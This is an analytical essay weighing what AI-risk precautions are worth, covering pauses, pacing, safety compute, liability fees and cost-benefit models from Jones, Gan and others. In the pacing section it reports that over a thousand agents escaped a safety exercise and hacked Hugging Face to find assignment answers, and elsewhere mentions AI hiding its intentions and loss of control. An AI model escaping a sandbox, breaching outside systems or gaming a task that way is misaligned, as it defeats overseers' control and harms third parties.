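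In Weitzman's model, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose each further standard deviation of warming halves people's consumption, and this doubles the harm to their welfare. In the four-observation example, each step beyond ten standard deviations makes the outcome only about a third less likely. Every step therefore adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total is infinite. Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything to avoid the danger. Weitzman instead concluded that the answer depends heavily on how bad economists assume the worst outcome could be, and that they should think of climate policy largely as insurance against extreme warming.

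William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, objected that the infinite total depends on assuming unlimited losses. The same assumption would require people to spend everything they had on deflecting asteroids, or on any other remote threat to civilisation. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions once the harm became clear.

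Nordhaus's point about unlimited losses applies to AI too. Valued at $80 quadrillion, extinction is a finite loss, so the calculation depends on its probability. Weitzman's mathematics doesn't give that probability, because it deals with a loss of unknown size. But his argument does show why a short record without disasters is poor evidence that a disaster is nearly impossible. Nordhaus's hope that people would change course in time is harder to apply to AI, because they couldn't change course after extinction or a permanent loss of control.

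### Ignorance about stopping AI

Opponents of a pause can use the same arguments. Nobody knows what would happen if governments stopped AI development. Rogue states might gain the advantage, as Broughel fears, or there might be a pandemic that more advanced AI could have stopped. If the odds are unknown both with and without a pause, it isn't obvious why that uncertainty is a reason for caution.

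Maximin can't be used to choose between building superintelligence and pausing, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. A pause could end that way through a secret project or an engineered plague. A supporter of the pause can reply that extinction is much less likely if we pause than if we build. That may well be true, but she is then comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

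A rough comparison can still be enough to show which option is safer. Someone might not know whether building superintelligence soon carries a 1% or a 20% risk of extinction, but be confident that a well-enforced pause carries less than half as much. The pause would then be safer anywhere in that range, though its drawbacks might still outweigh the added safety. That confidence would have to come from evidence about the pause itself, such as whether inspectors could find a secret project.

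A government can end a pause that is going badly, but nobody can undo an extinction. This favours waiting, provided that people learn something while they wait. Suppose a planned system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a year of testing has a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, in which case the developers would cancel the system. Waiting would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If testing had only a 1% chance of revealing the danger, waiting would lower the risk by 0.05 points.

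Some effects of a pause are irreversible. A careless rival that takes the lead may keep it, and some people will die of diseases that better AI could have cured. The argument also supports a ban less strongly than a pause, because a pause gives governments a date to review what they have learned and decide again, while the harms of a ban with no end date continue unless someone manages to repeal it.

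## What AI precautions cost and who pays

People who apply the insurance argument to AI assume that society, like a homeowner, can buy protection at a small, known price. This fairly describes safety research, but stricter precautions cost more, and their cost is harder to predict.

### Safety research

It is hard to find out how many dollars AI companies spend on safety. There are better figures for computing power, their main input, which safety researchers have to share with everyone else who needs it. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Bengio and others have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety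 and ethical use.

Gan, an economist, models what a larger share would cost. His imaginary company uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. It needs 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios and policy proposals. He treats it as a judgment rather than an estimate.

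The company can take computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from its work on stronger models. Taking it from customers keeps new models on schedule but gives customers less service in the meantime. Slowing the work on stronger models gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one, but customers wait longer for better service. Both options leave customers worse off, but in Gan's main case they lose less by giving up the computing power directly, because finishing the strongest model frees a great deal of it for their use.

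If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. A 25% risk would fall to 14%. Over five years, customers would lose only about 0.4% of their services, because computing power in the model doubles every six months and most of the services come later.

That apparent bargain depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a productivity that fits the AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk limits could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. In his model, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so doubling the share for safety research from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If real research is less productive than he assumes, the same small premium provides less protection.

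### Testing and delayed releases

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

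Public figures for the cost of safety evaluations are hard to find, but salaries are probably a small part of it. A team of twenty evaluators paid $1 million each would cost $20 million a year. A company loses much more if they find a problem that delays a release. If the company's revenue is $100 billion a year and the new model would raise that by 20%, a three-month delay costs $5 billion in revenue, and more if customers leave for a rival and don't return.

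Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares the cost of AI precautions to that of seatbelts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he points out that seatbelts and airbags make a car more expensive, and that nobody can build a safe car without spending anything on safety. He calls the equivalent costs for AI "safety taxes". Some of them are extra time rather than money, and he thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. His version of the analogy supports slowing down, unlike the usual one about a driver who buckles up in a few seconds.

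### What pacing would buy

By September 2026, Amodei had come to believe pacing was necessary, for two reasons. Progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

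Under the pacing Amodei describes, companies would keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, and the outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He then wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But he thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, when an open letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do both, so researchers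 now have something to study. This argument is plausible for alignment research but less convincing for laws and treaties, which governments could have started to negotiate in 2023 without advanced models to experiment on.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same scenario to ask when a 12-month break for safety research would do the most good. If research is equally productive throughout, the break works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The beginning is still best if stronger models make research three times as productive by the end, because early discoveries protect against every later model. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn also stops being useful as models improve. The best time is then the tenth month, but the advantage is small, a cut of 48 percentage points instead of 45. The scenario starts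 with AI that can automate software engineering, so it doesn't show whether 2023 was too early, but it does show that having better models to study later isn't enough reason to wait.

### What pacing would cost

The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could eventually limit each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. It admits that this is enormously high by aviation standards, since American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But it thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve.

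Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit the monthly risk and also to delay no new model by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. In his model, the rate of risk is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, *v* is how fast models are improving, *k* is the danger of each step forward, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the risk.

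Slowing down lowers *v* but also means spending more months with each dangerous model. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make a catastrophe more likely. In the scenario, a rule that left only 7.7% of computing power for work on stronger models would in that case raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

Suppose the government limits the risk from all companies together to about 5% a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to this task, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can stay within both the risk limit and the permitted delay.

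One policy works if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. It begins with a year of nothing but safety research, during which the company's computing power quadruples. The company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. If research is fully as productive as Gan assumes, the first stage can be shorter, and the company can serve customers again once development resumes.

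| Policy in Gan's scenario | Chance of catastrophe | Services customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| More safety research, with computing power taken from customers | 51% | About 0.4% over five years |
| Safety research alone for 7.5 months, then development | 8% | 4.1% over five years, and about half over the first two |
| Safety research alone for 12 months, then development, if research is only 69% as productive | 8% | 13% over five years, and all of them over the first two |

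The five-year percentages make these policies look less disruptive than they would feel to customers. Services in the model grow so quickly that the first two years make up very little of the five-year total. The last policy reduces that total by 13%, but it would leave customers, including any hospital that relied on the company's AI, without it for 30 months.

### A decade instead of a few years

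In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published a recommendation called Plan A. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

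Checking that both countries kept the agreement would be fairly cheap. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which governments could declare and inspect. The paper estimates that the first inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The main cost of AI precautions is slower progress, though *Plan A* forecasts that people will become extraordinarily rich anyway. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year despite the slowdown, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. These are bold forecasts, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the narrative as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty.

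The estimated cost of delaying AI depends heavily on forecasts of how much it will raise economic growth. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites earlier studies in which AI adds about 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth each year, while its own most extreme scenario has GDP 32% higher by 2030. A one-year delay would leave people about 1.5% poorer than they would otherwise have been if AI adds 1.5 points a year, but half as rich if the economy would otherwise double every year.

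Kokotajlo thinks that even after a decade of caution, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he likens to "playing Russian roulette with everyone." He prefers the plan because he expects the alternatives to be worse. The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that anything like it happens.

### Pauses and bans

The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project considers would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would keep earning money, and customers might get better service at first. But this pause mainly provides extra time. In Gan's model, safety researchers learn only half as fast as usual during the pause because they have no computing power of their own.

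Amodei still opposes a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He thinks a pause is infeasible, could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His worry about authoritarian states is reasonable, even though his company would lose a lot of business in a pause.

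In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get.

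Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some existing models might qualify, so the ban could cost far more than one that applied only to AI far beyond human abilities.

An analysis by the research institute RAND gives a rough idea of how much growth a ban could forgo. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace them completely. The economy grows faster in the second world, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. If growth would otherwise be 2%, ten years at the average difference would make the economy about 44% larger than it would have been. RAND treats these results as an upper bound because the analysis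 assumes that companies manage to make advanced AI safe. Supporters of a ban think companies are unlikely to manage this soon, so they believe most of the extra growth would not have happened even without a ban.

### Why nobody can fix the price in advance

A fire insurance policy states both the premium and the cover, but a government that slows AI can fix only the length of the delay or the level of risk, unless it knows how productive safety research will be. If it limits how much computing power goes into stronger models, it can predict the delay but not how much safer people will be. If it limits the monthly risk, the delay depends on how productive the research is. In Gan's scenario, the same risk limit causes a delay of 12 months if research goes as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

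A pause may also outlast its original purpose. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Some moratoriums do end quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research that began in 1974.

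Barnett expects an AI pause to be especially hard to end. An AI system might hide its intentions, so companies may never be able to prove that a new system is safe. Chips would also keep accumulating during the pause, and governments might hesitate to lift it for fear that capabilities would suddenly jump.

Even a modest chance that a pause lasts far longer than planned greatly raises the expected premium. If a government plans a six-month pause with a 10% chance of lasting twenty years, its expected length is almost two and a half years, nearly five times the plan.

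Enforcing a pause would become more intrusive as AI got cheaper to train. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years, and cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for computer vision about every nine months. If both trends continued through a ten-year pause, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $1,000. Inspectors could no longer rely on finding large data centres, and Barnett fears that a long pause would eventually require a global police state. This is a serious objection to a ban lasting generations, but it matters much less for a pause of a few years, because nearly all the relevant computing power would still be in large data centres.

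Plan A tries to delay the problem by also slowing research on algorithms. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader wanted to go further and make it a crime for researchers to spread advanced AI knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that this would slow progress but make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Such a law would also restrict free speech, and in the insurance analogy that restriction would be part of the premium.

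A pause in one country could also let another take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies copy much of their progress from American ones, so a pause in the United States would slow China too. Gan reports the group's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, one country could pause briefly on its own, but a long pause would need an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which leaves the length of the halt open.

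Barnett doubts that such an agreement would last. He compares breaking it to becoming a tax haven. Tax havens survive because each country that becomes one gains from it, and he expects a country that broke an AI agreement to gain much more.

### Lifting a pause

Supporters reply that a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed, which is a good reason to risk taking more precautions than necessary. But lifting a pause wouldn't undo all the harm it had done. Barnett worries about the deaths that better AI might have prevented, and also about lasting harm to institutions. He points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after communist rule ended, and thinks a surveillance state built to stop AI could have similarly lasting effects.

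The end of a pause could also be more dangerous than its beginning. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement broke down after several years, countries might race again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore provides for destroying data centres built after the agreement. The United States might put some of its new ones in Mongolia, and China might put some in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war. The cost of keeping a slowdown reversible could therefore include a decade's worth of new data centres.

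Home insurance usually runs for a year, after which the owner decides whether to renew. A pause could work the same way, under a law that expires unless legislators vote to extend it. The American proposals would instead continue a pause until the government acts. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until the new agency has rules in place. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another bill from Sanders, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, so construction would not resume if Congress did nothing.

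### Who pays and who benefits

A homeowner pays for insurance and collects the payout if her house burns. An AI company that slows down pays most of the immediate cost, but everyone in the world benefits from the added safety.

Suppose a company could reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points by slowing down for a year, but would lose $20 billion in profit. At $10 million per statistical life, the reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, or $80 trillion to humanity. If the company has a million shareholders and employees, the reduction is worth $10 billion to them, half of what they would lose. They could all want very much to survive and still prefer not to slow down. The incentive to slow down is even weaker if a rival would soon build the same system.

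Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Competition for recruits may well lead companies to adopt practices that are easy to copy. It is less likely to lead a company to accept falling a year behind, and Amodei wants government help with pacing, partly because the law makes it hard for rivals to agree to slow down together.

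The AI Futures Project would use the same incentives to enforce a minimum level of safety research. Companies would have to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety work and publish the results. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and, by publishing the results, give the benefits to its competitors. Published safety research also benefits competitors, which helps explain why companies may do too little of it unless the law requires more.

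If every company slowed down together, none would lose its place in the market. The burden would then fall on customers, investors and anyone waiting for something that better AI could provide. Some of them would gladly accept the delay for the extra safety and others would not, but a government can't slow AI for only the people who want it slower.

### Charging developers for the risk

Drivers buy liability insurance to pay the people they injure, and many places require it. This is a closer parallel to AI than home insurance or a seatbelt, because an AI developer, like a driver, creates a danger for other people. The think tank LawAI notes that car insurers also offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

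Something similar could work for smaller AI disasters. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could refuse to license a leading developer unless it held a minimum amount of catastrophe bonds. Investors would set aside the money before any disaster, so victims wouldn't depend on the developer being able to pay. This wouldn't work for extinction because, as Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, "there will be no humans left to sue".

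In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Nate Soares argues that AI developers should pay everyone they endanger in advance, and should pay more if they behave more recklessly. He thinks a company has no right to gamble with other people's lives if it keeps the winnings and they bear the losses. He compares this to air travel, where people accept a tiny risk that an airliner will crash into their house, and the airline could in principle pay each of them a small sum for it.

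At $10 million per statistical life, a developer whose system had a 5% chance of killing everyone would owe each person $500,000. The total would be $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times annual world output. If the chance were one in a million, the developer would owe $10 per person, or $80 billion in total, which a very successful company might be able to pay. The charge would effectively ban dangerous systems while allowing those whose developers could show they were safe enough.

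One reader of Soares's post objected that a payment made before any loss isn't insurance. That is true, and the payment is better described as a fee, like the one in Trout's government programme, except that the money would go to the people at risk. Whether anyone could set the fee matters more than what it is called.

Another reader estimated the fee from the superforecasters' 0.38% risk by 2100. Counting only lost economic output and spreading the payments over 77 years, he arrived at about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. Using the value of statistical lives instead would raise the figure to almost $4 trillion. Officials who can choose among such figures and among risk estimates have great power over which companies survive. One critic worried that they could use this power against any activity they disliked by claiming it might cause harm.

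Soares suggested that developers might pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI creates. A reader replied that a company planning to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% and carry on as before. Soares could avoid this problem by requiring cash, but then even a system with a very small risk and enormous expected benefits might be unaffordable.

If AI developers needed everyone's consent, a single rich person could stop them. One commenter said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that no sum would be enough if he already had $50 million. A court could set a standard price instead, as courts do when a government takes land for a road, but some people would then have to accept a risk of death that they would have refused at any price.

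Soares didn't expect any government to adopt the scheme, and he said it wasn't a finished policy. He argued that even someone who distrusts government should object to companies taking risks they can't pay for. In practice, he wants governments to jointly shut down advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely. In this version of the insurance argument, developers owe the premium and should stop because they can't afford it.

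## How much spending cost-benefit models support

In the home insurance version of the argument, the premium is modest. A few economists and philosophers have estimated how large a premium would be worth paying, using the methods governments apply to road safety and pollution. They find that it could be very large, since even a premium that is small compared with the expected loss can cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

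### Jones's sum

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to nearly 6% of GDP a year, which Jones rounds down to 5%.

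That is the value of removing the whole risk. To find out how much to spend on a measure that removes only part of it, Jones asks when society should stop adding money. Suppose it raises its spending on mitigation, his word for measures that lower the risk, by 1%. The extra cost is 1% of what it already spends. The benefit is the resulting fall in risk multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. Society should keep spending more until the two are equal, which gives the condition

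*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption.

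For a cautious example, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, each person would pay about $1,000. Spending 1% more would cost each person $10 and lower the risk by one in a million (0.01% of 1%). At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10. Nationally, 1.8% of GDP is more than $550 billion a year. Jones thinks an effectiveness of at least 0.01 is plausible but gives no evidence for the number.

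### The full model

Jones also builds a model in which each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, cutting the total from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%. The model gives no weight to future generations.

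| Case in Jones's model | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| $5 million per statistical life | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

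Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Both figures average the best spending for each set of inputs, which isn't the same as the best spending for a government that doesn't know the inputs.

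In 33% of the main runs, the best spending was zero. The model gives this result when the product of three numbers is less than one: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years before the danger arrives, and the amount people would pay to remove all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline these are about 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is about 3. If the risk were a tenth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the product would fall below one and the best spending would again be zero.

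These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered. He repeated the 8% average in a Stanford interview with Gilson (2026).

### A decade's spending at one year's price

The baseline result conflicts with the calculation Jones began with. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 but lower the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $100,000 per point.

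The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of lost consumption as one. The same error appears in the product used to decide whether to spend anything. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, whether society spends it all at once or over a decade. The total cost is a year's GDP either way, so the factor of ten doesn't belong in the product. Without it, the product is about 0.3.

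With this corrected, the best spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first 1% of GDP would cost about $850 per person and lower the risk by one in 29,000, which is worth $345. The best spending also falls to zero in every other case in the table except the last, which counts a future generation and where it is about 5% of GDP a year. In the cautious example, the right share is 1.8% of GDP for one year's spending. If society had to keep spending for ten years to get the same reduction in risk, the share would be 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

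With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected model supports spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median researcher's estimate, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion therefore holds for many researchers' estimates of the risk, but not for the 1% he chose to be conservative, unless safety spending works much better than he assumed.

### Paying for certain safety

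In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model a planner who would give up a large share of consumption every year, forever, for a safe AI future. Even for the risks they associate with LeCun, the lowest share is about 12%. With the paper's baseline assumptions of 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is 25%. A very patient planner who expected 40% growth would give up more than 98%.

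If the payment removed only half of the risk instead of all of it, the lowest answer would be about 6%.

The planner who gives up 12% of consumption is removing a much larger risk than LeCun's views imply. Growiec and Prettner assume a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, but only if AI has taken over the main decisions in society. Their illustration of LeCun's views puts the chance of a takeover at 0.5%, so the total extinction risk is about 0.01%, roughly 1/200 of the risk the planner removes. If she had to pay without knowing whether AI would take over, the lowest estimate would be about 0.06% of consumption and the baseline about 0.14%. Those would still be large sums worldwide, but they are unlikely to shock anyone.

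The model's spending estimates also depend on the value it assigns to being alive. Its results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed for life to be better than death, presumably because it measures consumption in dollars and sets that minimum at one dollar a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the lowest estimate would be about 5% rather than 12%.

### The paradox of doom

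Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that warning people about extinction could make them spend less to prevent it.

People who may not live to enjoy their savings have a reason to spend now. For someone entirely selfish, it makes no difference whether the danger is their own death or everyone's. Parents have less reason to spend now because their children can use the savings if they die. In the simplest version of the model, where family size stays the same, ordinary mortality gives parents no reason to spend sooner. But extinction would kill their children too, so the risk of it makes even devoted parents value future benefits less. A benefit thirty years away counts for 74% of its full value if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and only 21% if the risk is 5% a year.

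Growiec and Prettner conclude that the incentive to invest in avoiding a danger weakens as the danger grows, except for people who believe a particular measure will work.

The paradox that a higher risk can make a safety measure less valuable arises for small measures against a danger that never goes away. At a constant extinction risk of 5% a year, humanity can expect about 20 more years, and at 1% about 100. Permanently cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points would add about 11 years at 1% but less than half a year at 5%, where something else would probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Cutting the risk to 0.1% would raise the expectation to 1,000 years in both cases, and so would add more where the risk started at 5%. The paradox matters much less if the danger is concentrated in the few years when people first build superintelligence, as it is in Jones's model, because anyone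 who survives those years can expect a long future.

The paper is purely theoretical and offers no evidence that people who hear about extinction risk become less patient. But it suggests that campaigners should explain what would reduce the danger as well as how great it is.

### No need to count future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democratic government shouldn't use this argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, such as cutting Social Security to pay for sealed underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much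 more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if future generations don't matter.

Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for pandemics) to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

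They then list measures the American government could take, including developing prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive.

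These assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate are cautious. With more typical ones, and the 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. But the result depends on the reduction in risk, for which their evidence is much weaker. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about our own, and say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

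AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation is little help in deciding whether to spend hundreds of billions on AI. It is a good argument for spending the $10 billion, because on the same cautious assumptions that money would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000.

How much spending the models support also depends on whose lives a government counts. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

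### What an extra dollar buys

All these models need an estimate of how much an extra dollar reduces risk, and this input has the least evidence behind it. In Jones's baseline, $310 billion lowers the risk by one in 29,000. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by one in 1,000, more than twenty times as much per dollar, though their spending covers three dangers instead of one. In Gan's scenario, seven and a half months of safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 8%. None of them measured these effects, and each of their conclusions could change if the others' estimates were right.

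Discussing Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noted the huge uncertainty about its inputs but praised Jones for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data. That is fair, and the model is useful for showing which inputs matter, but running 10 million simulations doesn't add evidence about any of them. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. This assumption guarantees that spending works fairly well in most of the runs.

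Jones also guesses how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In the formula, they diminish so slowly that the last dollar of the first $310 billion does 99% as much good as the first dollar. Returns on real research budgets rarely hold up this well. According to *Future-proofing*, a *New York Times* column reprinted by DT Next, the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. Jones doesn't say how anyone would spend $300 billion, which would pay for 300,000 researchers every year at $1 million each. The first few billion dollars could go to the best people and ideas, but much of the rest might go to weak projects.

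Safety research might instead achieve little until it solves some central problem, and then remove most of the risk at once. In that case, a large programme could be well worth its cost even if a small one were a waste of money.

Diminishing returns weaken the case for spending 8% of GDP much more than the case for spending several times the current amount. In his August slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That is a thousand times 2024 spending, so a government could start well below that level and learn what the money achieves before committing the rest.

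### The Covid benchmark

Jones supports his numbers with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost about 4% of GDP when people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so Jones suggests similar spending could be worthwhile. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44% of people.

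The comparison shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when many lives are in danger, but not that the loss was worth it. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the response, and judging it would require knowing how many more would have died without it. The 0.3% figure counts only the deaths that happened.

People could also protect themselves from Covid. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that visits to businesses fell by about 60% early in the pandemic, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that fall. Most of it came from people who stayed at home to avoid a disease that was already killing others. Nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe by staying at home, so before anyone had died, governments would have to impose most of the cost of preventing one.

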